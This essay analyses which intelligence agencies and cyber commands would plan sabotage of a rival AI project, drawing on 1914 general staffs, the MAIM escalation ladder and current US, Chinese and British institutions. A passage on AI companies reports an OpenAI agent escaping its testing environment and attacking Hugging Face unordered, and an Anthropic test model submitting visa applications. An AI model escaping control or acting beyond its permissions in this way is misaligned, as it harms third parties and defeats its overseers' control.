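# Intelligence agencies and cyber commands as the planners of action against a rival AI project

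## Sabotage of a rival AI project, and the general staffs of 1914

A rival AI project is another state's effort, public or private, to build AI systems that might give it a decisive advantage. A government that fears such a project can race it, bargain over it, strengthen its own defenses against the results, or try to stop it. Stopping it requires a sabotage option, which is a prepared way to slow or disable the project by cyber operation, covert action or physical strike. Some office has to build that option beforehand. Its officials must learn where the project's computers and people are, judge what would delay the project and for how long, and write the plan.

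Suppose intelligence officers tell a head of government that a rival is months away from a decisive AI system, and the leader asks what the state can do about it. The answer will come largely from intelligence agencies and military cyber commands, which spy on foreign technology and break into foreign networks. The leader has few ways to check that answer. If the agencies report that one operation is ready, that it will work only this month and that they have prepared nothing milder, they have already made much of the decision for the leader.

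In July 1914, in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, the officers who wrote Europe's war plans told emperors and ministers that only a few moves were possible. Many writers think this advice helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a world war. How closely today's intelligence agencies and cyber commands resemble those officers is debatable.

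### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known version of the idea of sabotaging a rival's AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The three define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

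*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence faces two threats to its survival. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or it may keep control and use the system to develop weapons that no other state can counter, perhaps including ways around nuclear deterrence. The watching state will therefore disable the project before the rival finishes it. Because every state can foresee this, the paper predicts that none will dare to bid openly for dominance. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first without suffering a devastating reply.

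"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its hypothetical example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become unassailable before the other side caught up.

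Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions as a ladder of escalation. Espionage is the lowest rung. Covert sabotage comes next, disguised so that the developers may mistake the damage for ordinary failure, followed by overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Physical strikes on the same targets come after that, and wider conflict, including threats against things unrelated to AI, is at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they urge states to improve their cyberattack capabilities to avoid them. They also want the powers to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

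In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter rivals. They argue that AI development has no clear red line, that rivals can see little of it, that an attack might fail, and that the attacker would risk nuclear escalation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated about a 25 percent chance that sabotage and the threat of it would slow AI development by at least six months.

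Someone has to prepare the sabotage of a rival AI project, even if the threat of it deters nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, treat this as the easy part. They write that intelligence officers need little excuse to spy on rival AI development, and a cyber command needs little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres, because such work is their mandate even when the stakes are low. Delaney includes contingency war plans among the measures that supporters of MAIM could adopt, arguing that they would give better options to a leader who suddenly decides to halt a rival. Both assume that planning widens a leader's choices, but on a common reading of 1914 it narrowed them.

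### Preventive and preemptive action

The case for sabotage also blurs the distinction between preventive and preemptive action, which runs through the literature on 1914. Preventive action stops a threat that a state expects later, while preemptive action forestalls an attack that it thinks is imminent. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) distinguishes the two by motive. A state preempts because there is an advantage to moving first, and it wages preventive war because it sees the balance of power turning against it and prefers to fight now.

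*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of "AI preemption" and compare it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Preventive is the better word for most of what they describe, since a rival whose system is still in training is not about to attack anyone. They would answer that sole possession of superintelligence is itself an imminent threat to every other state's existence. But they also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that much warning lets a state choose when to act, or hold off.

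Governments have held off from preventive attacks before, and Hendrycks and colleagues recall two that the United States did not carry out. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Both motives were at work in 1914. The younger Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, feared that Russia's growing army would make a later war unwinnable, and claimed to see no alternative to preventive war. Once the crisis began, the fear of letting the other side move first added to the fear of decline.

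### The general staff and the German war plan

A general staff is a permanent body of officers that plans in peacetime how the state would fight, including whom it would call up, where the armies would assemble, how they would get there and what they would do first. Prussia developed the model in the nineteenth century, and other powers copied it. In Germany, the chief of the General Staff could advise the Kaiser directly, without going through the chancellor or the war minister.

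Railways gave these officers much of their importance. The continental armies consisted largely of reservists who lived at home. Mobilising meant calling these men up, equipping them and carrying them to the frontier, and only trains could move so many so fast. Staff officers wrote the timetables long in advance, unit by unit. A late change on one line could disrupt traffic on others, and the officers who had written the timetables were the ones who could tell what harm a change would do.

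Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. The Schlieffen Plan, named after Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, sent most of the army west through Belgium to defeat France within weeks, and only then east against the slower Russians. According to Van Evera, German planners believed that France would attack anyway once Germany was at war with Russia, and that Germany's odds were best at the start because it mobilised faster than its enemies combined. They saw France as easier to reach than Russia and able to do more damage sooner, and they expected Britain to arrive too late to matter. This reasoning made sense if attack was as strong as they supposed. Van Evera thinks an older plan, by Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, would have served Germany better and might have kept the war in Eastern Europe. It called for defence in the west and a limited attack on Russia.

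The German route west ran through Liège, a Belgian fortress city near the German border. German troops had to seize it before the Belgians readied its defences and destroyed the bridges and tunnels nearby. The plan therefore sent standing army units across the frontier as soon as the Kaiser ordered mobilisation, long before the main armies had assembled. Other powers could mobilise and wait, but the German plan combined mobilising with attacking. Germany invaded Luxembourg on 1 August, the day of the mobilisation order.

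### The exchange of 1 August

That afternoon, with the order already signed, a telegram from the German ambassador in London reached Berlin. It seemed to offer British and French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm II saw a chance to fight only Russia and told Moltke to send the whole army east.

The Kaiser wanted to send the army east, but Moltke refused. "The deployment of millions cannot be improvised," he said, and an army sent at such short notice would arrive as a disorganised armed mob with no arrangements for supply. The Kaiser secured only a pause at the Luxembourg border. It ended late that evening, when London made clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and Moltke was allowed to go ahead in the west.

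His answer was true in a narrow sense, since the staff had no current timetable for sending the army east and could not write one overnight. But the staff had created this problem itself. It had kept such a plan up to date until 1913, when Moltke himself let it lapse. Van Evera adds that many observers thought German soldiers exaggerated how hard it would have been to turn the army east. After the war Hermann von Staab, a general of the railway service, published calculations meant to show that four of the seven armies in the west could have gone east by the middle of August. Whether or not Staab was right, the Kaiser had nobody else in the room on 1 August who could have told him the turn was possible.

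Russian ministers had faced the same difficulty days earlier. On 28 July they announced a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only, partly as a warning. Their generals then told them that no plan for one existed, and that improvising it would disrupt the railways and leave the northern frontier open to Germany. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Van Evera suspects that officers deliberately left partial mobilisation unplanned because they thought it dangerous and feared that civilians might use a plan if they had one. Direct evidence is scarce, so he infers this from what Russian officers believed on related questions. He also warns against overstating the importance of the Russian timetable, because Germany apparently decided to attack after hearing only of the partial mobilisation.

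### Why armies preferred the offensive

The rapid-firing rifles, machine guns and barbed wire of the day favoured defenders, as the fighting in South Africa and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. Yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. They believed that attacking first was far better than defending, which Van Evera calls the "cult of the offensive". One argument for it came from the French general Ferdinand Foch, who claimed to prove that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, the attackers have a margin of 1,000 bullets a minute; if each fires ten times, the margin is 10,000. Foch did not account for the defenders being in trenches while the attackers walked towards them.

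In 1984, three American political scientists sought the source of such beliefs in the interests of military organisations. Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. The organisational argument begins with uncertainty. An army can seldom practise under realistic conditions, and its enemy is trying to upset its plans. An attacking army picks the time and place and carries out what it has rehearsed, while a defending army has to react. Civilians add to the uncertainty. A later essay by Posen, as summarised by the Niskanen Center, lists domestic politics and possible intervention by the officials who supply an army's resources among the sources of uncertainty. An offensive plan protects the army's autonomy because it is technical and fast and leaves ministers little to adjust once it starts. It also requires larger forces, which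 means larger budgets, and promises quick victories, which bring prestige.

Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, stresses how poorly military doctrine fit the technology of the time. The strength of the defence should have made Europe stable, but every state feared invasion because every army planned to attack. Snyder traces the French doctrine to officers' fear that republican politicians would reduce the army to a short-service militia backed by reservists. All-out attack seemed to require long-serving regulars, so the doctrine gave officers a reason to keep the kind of army they wanted.

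Van Evera traces how belief in the offensive spread from the general staffs to the cabinets. Spokesmen for the German military, he argues, exaggerated both the threat to Germany and the benefits of empire to serve their own organisation's interests, and civilians came to share their outlook. If attack is overwhelmingly strong, a botched or partial mobilisation risks disaster, so a minister who wants to change the plan at the last minute appears to be gambling with the country's safety. The belief therefore gave the planners an influence over statesmen that the timetables alone would not have given them.

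The theory describes a tendency, and there have been exceptions. The elder Moltke led the same General Staff as Schlieffen but planned to stay on the defensive in the west. Posen compares the organisational account with balance-of-power theory, which predicts that civilians will take control of military doctrine when foreign threats grow. An institution's interest in attacking is therefore a guide to the advice it will give, but not to whether the leader will take it.

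Marc Trachtenberg disputes the picture of statesmen trapped by their generals. Van Evera relies on the historian Luigi Albertini, who held that Europe's leaders "had no knowledge of what mobilization actually was" and treated it as a costly precaution. *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (Trachtenberg, 1991) replies that the civilians who mattered knew full well that general mobilisation would lead to war when they chose it. The Tsar's behaviour on 30 July supports this. Nicholas II balked at the order because he did not want the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths, and he gave way only when his foreign minister, a civilian, insisted. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) likewise describes the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as taking a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the Balkans while accepting that it might grow into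 a continental one. Trachtenberg's reply weakens the claim that leaders were ignorant more than the claim that they had few options. Bethmann could know that mobilisation meant war and still not know about the plan to attack Liège, which determined how little time for diplomacy would remain after the order.

### Five features for comparison

The history gives five features to look for in today's intelligence agencies and cyber commands. An agency may well have only some of them.

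1. Sole possession of planning knowledge. The German planners kept the attack on Liège so secret that Bethmann, Admiral Tirpitz, who headed the naval office, and possibly the Kaiser himself did not know of it. The test for a modern agency is whether anyone outside it can check its claim that an operation is feasible, or that a milder one is not.

2. An institutional preference for offence. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, which a historians' discussion on the Cambridge Blog takes up, Moltke called for war "the sooner the better", according to an admiral's diary. For an agency that both spies and sabotages, much depends on which of the two brings it money, independence and standing.

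3. A rigid plan. The Kaiser and the Russian ministers each wanted a smaller war than their staffs had prepared. A sabotage option resembles these plans if it comes only in one size, or if nobody can halt it once it has begun.

4. Time pressure. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost ten to twelve miles of territory. On 30 July Moltke told the Austrians that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Officials across Europe treated a lead of one to three days as significant. They were largely wrong about how much a short lead could win, but the belief was enough to hurry them.

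5. Weak civilian checks. No German minister or parliamentary committee had the power to examine the war plan and reject it. France shows that such a check was possible at the time. Joffre, too, wanted to be free to march into Belgium first, and in 1912 the civilian government refused him.

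## Who holds the plans, the access and the expertise today

A government that wanted to stop a rival AI project today would have to gather plans, access and expertise from several institutions. The plans state what to attack, with what forces and in what order. Access means an existing foothold in the target's networks, supply chain or personnel, and a cyber operation cannot start without one. The government would also need expertise in how engineers build AI systems, to judge whether a given loss would delay the rival by a week or a year. In 1914, by contrast, the German General Staff wrote the war plan, ran the railway timetables that would set it in motion, and employed nearly everyone who could judge whether it would work.

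When different groups hold the plans, the access and the expertise, a leader can check some of what the planners report. The Kaiser had no way to check Moltke's claim that the army could not turn east. An American president told that an operation would set a Chinese laboratory back by a year could ask engineers who have trained similar AI systems to judge that estimate. But the engineers would know nothing about the foothold or how long it would last, so the president would still have to rely on the agency proposing the operation to report on both.

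The table shows which of the main bodies hold the plans, the access and the expertise. Its entries are based on each body's general mission, and some are inferences. No public document shows that any of these bodies has prepared an option to sabotage an AI project.

| Country | Body | Plans | Access | Expertise in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cyber Command | Cyber operations, and the cyber part of other commands' war plans | Some of its own; relies heavily on the NSA | Growing, mostly in using AI for its own work |
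| United States | National Security Agency | Supports military plans | Probably the largest American share, in foreign networks | A new AI organisation and a new China organisation |
| United States | CIA | Proposals for covert action | Human sources and suppliers | Little on record |
| United States | Indo-Pacific Command and Joint Staff | Physical strikes | Bases, aircraft and missiles in place of a network foothold | Little on record |
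| United States | Energy Department laboratories | None known | None known | Supercomputing and foreign nuclear programmes |
| United States | Commerce Department testing centre | None known | None known | Tests of American and Chinese models |
| United States | AI companies | None known | None known | Most knowledge of how to build frontier systems, and the strongest cyber-capable models |
| China | Cyberspace Force | Military cyber operations | Unclear how it divides with the ministry | Unknown |
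| China | Ministry of State Security | Unknown | Networks, human sources and hired hackers | Unknown |
| Britain | National Cyber Force | Cyber operations | Through GCHQ and MI6 | Little on record |
| Britain | GCHQ | Supports the National Cyber Force | Foreign networks | Little on record; a separate institute tests models |
| Israel | Unit 8200 | Cyber operations within military planning | Foreign networks | Uses AI on intercepted material |

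### Cyber Command, the NSA and the dual hat

United States Cyber Command conducts the American military's operations in computer networks. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, ordered its creation in June 2009. In 2017 the first Trump administration directed that it become a full combatant command, equal in rank to the commands that run American forces in the Pacific and in Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists four missions: defending critical infrastructure, defending the military's own networks, working with allies, and fitting cyber operations into the other commands' campaigns and plans. This planning role makes it the nearest American equivalent of a general staff for cyber sabotage, since a regional commander who wants a network disabled has to ask Cyber Command what that would take. For the 2025 fiscal year Congress gave it about $2.7 billion,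 of which $1.6 billion paid for operations and upkeep and $1.0 billion for research and testing.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which shares a site with Cyber Command at Fort Meade in Maryland, holds much of the access. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects the American government's codes. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), the Spanish text of a Washington Post report, puts the NSA's workforce at more than 30,000, larger than the CIA's. Its Tailored Access Operations unit, founded in 1997, takes on the hardest targets. The NSA dropped the unit's name in 2016 and moved its hackers to various other offices. In 2026 the agency put the unit back together, and a former official told the Post that the unit's budget would rise significantly from 1 October. The amount is secret,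 as is the NSA's whole budget.

The most detailed public figures on the NSA's access date from 2011. According to budget documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the agency had spying software on nearly 69,000 machines abroad but could make full use of only about 8,400 of them, even with a staff of 1,870 on the programme. Some access may therefore go unused because the agency lacks the staff to exploit it. If the proportion is similar today, the NSA could have a way into a company connected to a Chinese AI project without having used it for an operation.

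Staff shortages help explain why Cyber Command wants AI of its own. Its budget request for "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). According to the budget documents, operators must process data and respond to threats faster than people can alone. The documents also mention identifying malicious activity, which is largely defensive work, so the increase is weak evidence of a growing interest in attack.

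One officer runs both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the dual hat. General Joshua Rudd of the Army, who spent most of his earlier career in special operations, has held both posts since March 2026. He answers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies.

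The dual hat, under which one person leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, dates from the command's first years, when it borrowed staff, equipment and money from the NSA. Its defenders think it still gives the military the quickest way to turn access gained through spying into an operation. A 2022 study concluded that having two separate leaders would make protecting the country more costly and less decisive, General Timothy Haugh, who later held both jobs, reported to Congress. Because the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored that study, the Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of an independent one. Congress has forbidden the Pentagon to split the posts until Pentagon leaders certify that doing so would not harm Cyber Command unacceptably.

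Critics have long pointed out that a spy agency and a military command can want different things from the same foothold in a network. The NSA may want to keep listening, while Cyber Command may want to use the foothold for a single operation, even though that would end the access. Officials use the term "intelligence gain/loss" for weighing an operation's benefits against the source it would expose. If the two bodies had separate chiefs, a serious disagreement would reach the defense secretary unresolved. Under the dual hat, one officer leads both and can settle much of the disagreement at Fort Meade before sending up a single recommendation. Other agencies that rely on the same source can still object, so the president may hear other views.

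The planners at Fort Meade have had much less stability than Moltke's officers, who had years to refine one plan. Haugh left as head of both the NSA and Cyber Command in April 2025, and Lieutenant General William Hartman was acting commander of Cyber Command for most of a year. The Senate confirmed Rudd on 10 March 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*. Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026) dates his arrival to 20 March and reports that the NSA has lost nearly 2,000 people since Donald Trump returned to office.

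Rudd has since begun the NSA's largest reorganisation in at least a decade. He is setting up five organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, and wants them fully working by mid-January 2027. A former official told the Post that Rudd admitted his team did not know how it would manage this and would rush into decisions it could reverse. Paul Nakasone, who held both jobs before Haugh, called the overhaul "probably needed" but warned that its success depends on execution and on a workforce under pressure from retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

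The new design separates the people who would have to cooperate against a rival AI project. Infobae reports that Tailored Access Operations will come under the director for global intelligence, while the China and AI organisations will each have their own director. An operation against a Chinese AI laboratory would draw on all three. In September it was still unclear whether the new organisations would replace the agency's existing divisions or be added above them.

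### The CIA and the planners of a physical strike

The CIA gets its access mainly through people and suppliers. It recruits foreign officials and engineers, and it has sometimes owned the supplier. For decades the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and read many of the messages those governments sent. If a well-protected AI project keeps its most important computers off the internet, an employee or an equipment supplier could be the only way in.

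The CIA also carries out most covert action, which American law defines as activity to influence conditions abroad when the government intends to hide its role. A plan to make a laboratory's equipment fail quietly could begin as a CIA proposal and never pass through Cyber Command. Such a proposal could start in either of the mission centres the agency set up in October 2021, one for China and one for technology. How many of their staff understand AI development is not public.

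A physical strike on a Chinese data centre would fall to US Indo-Pacific Command, the regional command in Hawaii responsible for any war with China. It writes the war plans for its region, and Cyber Command and the other supporting commands add their parts. The Joint Staff in Washington reviews those plans for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser. The chairman commands no forces, because orders run from the president through the defense secretary to the regional commander.

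A handful of specialists can hold the knowledge of a target that a strike requires. After American bombers attacked Iran's buried uranium plant at Fordow in June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that two members of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, had studied the site for more than fifteen years. They concluded early on that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it, and their work contributed to the development of one. Their expertise was of a familiar physical kind, covering rock, concrete and ventilation.

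Data centres are far easier to hit than Fordow. Iranian missiles struck Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf in 2026 and knocked some American military systems offline, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Military planners could assess the damage to such a building from photographs. They would find it harder to tell whether destroying it had stopped an AI project, because the developer might keep copies of its models elsewhere and move the work to other machines.

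### The laboratories, the testing centre and the AI companies

American officials could put that question to three kinds of institution outside the intelligence agencies. The first are the Energy Department's national laboratories, among them Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge, which design nuclear weapons, study foreign nuclear programmes and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Their staff know how much power and cooling a giant computing site needs and how long one takes to build. According to press accounts, laboratory scientists helped to prepare Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The laboratories are therefore a likely place to test an operation against computing equipment, although no public evidence connects them with planning one against an AI project.

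The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what models can do. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged that they trailed the leading American ones. The centre can measure a rival's progress from released models, but it could not test a secret project, which is the kind a government would worry about most. Testing of American models depends on their developers' cooperation. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report in Arabic, describes how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials discussed pre-release tests in November 2026, under a June executive order that relies on companies volunteering.

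The companies that build frontier models have most of the expertise. Their engineers know how long a project takes to recover from losing a large computing cluster, and how far its progress depends on a few people. An intelligence agency can hire some of these engineers and question others, but its knowledge soon goes out of date because it does not train frontier models itself. Unlike the railway experts of 1914, who served in the military, today's experts work for private firms. Many have no security clearance, and a good number would refuse to help.

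Companies also own the AI models that are best at breaking into networks. The NSA worked around a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to get the company's advanced model Mythos, Infobae reports. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. OpenAI had not ordered the attack. The episode is evidence that a commercial model can do work that once required a skilled team of government hackers, and that its developer may not fully control it.

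A president could use the companies to test an agency's claims, but their own interests would give them reasons to shade the answer in either direction. A firm that competes with Chinese laboratories would gain from their delay but might lose heavily if China retaliated against American data centres. Some company staff may already know how the government plans from having worked there, though not what its current plans are. Sasha Baker, who heads national security policy at OpenAI, was earlier the Pentagon's acting under secretary for policy, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The holder of that post helps the defense secretary review contingency plans. There is no public sign that the government has asked a company to help plan against a Chinese laboratory.

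### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton, the country's senior intelligence official, in charge of it. Nothing made public gives the force any operational role, though its name and leadership could suggest that it would plan action against a Chinese AI project.

The name uses the administration's term for AI. Five days earlier, Trump had signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The phrase covers all AI, not only superintelligence in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense.

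Three officials lead the Super Intelligence Force with Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump described their task as coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes him as saying they will also handle the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Michael's Pentagon job is research and engineering, and none of the four leaders represents Cyber Command, the CIA or the Joint Staff. *US spy chief tapped as White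 House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new role as leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period therefore ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, via Bloomberg, that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

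Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that AI company chiefs signed in September. Michael is building a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), published four days after the first meeting, reported that the group was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

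Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's duties as including "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" to the United States. A foreign state attacking with AI would be such a threat, and an ambitious official could stretch the phrase to cover a foreign state that was only building the AI. But planning a response to an attack is different from planning to sabotage a project, and no account of the meetings mentions plans for sabotage.

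Later news concerns companies and incidents too. On 12 November the members discussed how to encourage banks, energy firms and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks. On 3 December they met six companies that had signed the accord. As a result, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

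The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force's remit includes misuse of AI by foreign states, and it is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It works through investigations and prosecutions.

Clayton still matters to the question of sabotage because he chairs the president's main group on AI and is one of Rudd's two superiors. He is well placed to pass concerns about Chinese progress to the people who have the access, or to pass their warnings to the president. He has told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News, citing Reuters. As director of national intelligence, however, he does not command Cyber Command's operations; those orders come through Hegseth.

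### Whether anyone has written a plan

The most explicit public call for planning came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with many former officials on its staff. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close or already exists. CNAS defines AGI as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The paper recommends that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to reach AGI. It also recommends that the government track the inputs to AGI and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

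The lead author, Jacob Stokes, served on the national security staff under Barack Obama. His report considers sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and in passages quoted by TechRadar he suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. At an online event in early September, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the NSA should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. They would also have to work out which facilities to attack, which weapons to use, and how likely an attack would be to start a general war.

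Stokes wants the planners to start from the technology, just as officials had to learn how nuclear weapons worked before they could make policy about them. But CNAS itself sees a difficulty, because AGI may arrive gradually and in ways that outsiders cannot observe, and then the "when" in the exercise would have no obvious answer. CNAS also doubts that AGI is the main goal of Chinese AI work now, and argues that a state which built AGI would not automatically dominate the other. A president who accepted those points would need stronger evidence to act than a warning that a Chinese laboratory was close to AGI.

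William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that striking data centres over how China might someday use them would be reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies more to carrying out a strike than to rehearsing the decision. An exercise might well persuade officials that a strike was a bad idea, but it could also leave behind a target list and an office with a reason to keep it current, as the yearly revisions of the German war plan did.

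Stokes's wording suggests that he thinks the agencies have not done this work, but he left government years ago and would not necessarily know. A proposal in Congress gives a little more evidence. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI, partly "to inform intelligence collection requirements", which set out what the agencies should look for. If legislators thought the Pentagon still lacked these definitions, a detailed plan tied to China's progress towards AGI probably did not exist, or the amendment's sponsors did not know about it.

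The government classifies war plans and covert operations whether they are elaborate or barely begun, so its silence adds almost nothing to this evidence. The Obama administration, for example, prepared cyberattacks on Iran's air defences, communications and power grid in case nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Thousands of people worked on the plan, called Nitro Zeus, but the press revealed it only in 2016, after the United States had reached its nuclear agreement with Iran.

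Silence is also consistent with a partial plan. American plans for a war with China may already target power stations and communications that AI laboratories depend on, though for other reasons. The NSA probably spies on some Chinese AI companies because they matter to the economy and the army. Such preparation falls within the agencies' ordinary missions, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. In a crisis, a president might therefore receive an option quickly adapted from a war plan designed for another purpose. It would resemble the Tsar's partial mobilisation of 1914, which his generals had never worked out, more than Germany's detailed Schlieffen Plan.

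The silence gives Beijing little reassurance either. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the CNAS report highly inflammatory and stressed how close its authors are to the US government. It suggested that such ideas might become policy when think-tank staff return to government. The article is propaganda aimed partly at foreign readers, and it cannot establish what Chinese planners believe. Still, a Chinese officer whose job is to prepare for the worst would have little reason to assume that the Americans have no plan.

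### China, Britain and Israel

In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015, and moved the cyber units into a separate Cyberspace Force. The new force answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. A defence ministry spokesman described its work as defensive, saying it guards the country's borders in cyberspace and counters intrusions. Its plans, budget and most of its internal organisation are secret.

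The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, handles both foreign espionage and domestic counter-intelligence. It works through provincial bureaus and hires private companies. In February 2024 a leak from i-Soon, one such contractor, showed that the firm sold hacking services and stolen data to state security and police offices. Access could therefore be spread across many offices and firms, and a provincial bureau or contractor might have a foothold in an American AI company that no planner in Beijing had asked for or knew about.

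American officials say that China already has the kind of access that sabotaging an AI project would require, but to other targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hartman told the Senate in 2025 that China kept "persistent access" to critical infrastructure in the United States so that it could attack in a crisis. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used against such infrastructure, according to a headline collected in the Hoover Institution's *US Lead in the AI Race with China Is Rapidly Narrowing*. China denies such charges. Power and communications firms also supply data centres, so access to their systems might be used to disrupt an AI project. No public evidence shows that China obtained its access for that purpose.

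The MSS and the Cyberspace Force have separate chiefs, one in the civilian government and the other in the military, and China has no known equivalent of the American dual hat. Xi heads both the Communist Party and the military commission, so a dispute over whether to spy on an American laboratory or disable it might have to go to him. Two of the larger gaps in the public record are whether the two bodies share their access in practice and what part China's AI companies play. Those companies could tell Beijing as much about the weak points of an American project as American companies could tell Washington about a Chinese one.

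Britain's National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, is a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It also includes people from MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and is based at Samlesbury in Lancashire. Its planners therefore work alongside the people who hold the access, as they do at Fort Meade, but both the foreign secretary and the defence secretary have a say in what the force does.

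In a 2023 public account of its methods, the National Cyber Force said it prefers covert operations that weaken an adversary's confidence in its own technology and information. This resembles the covert rung on the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the account named no AI project as a target. British expertise in frontier models is concentrated in the AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that tests them for dangerous abilities. How much the institute shares with the National Cyber Force is not public.

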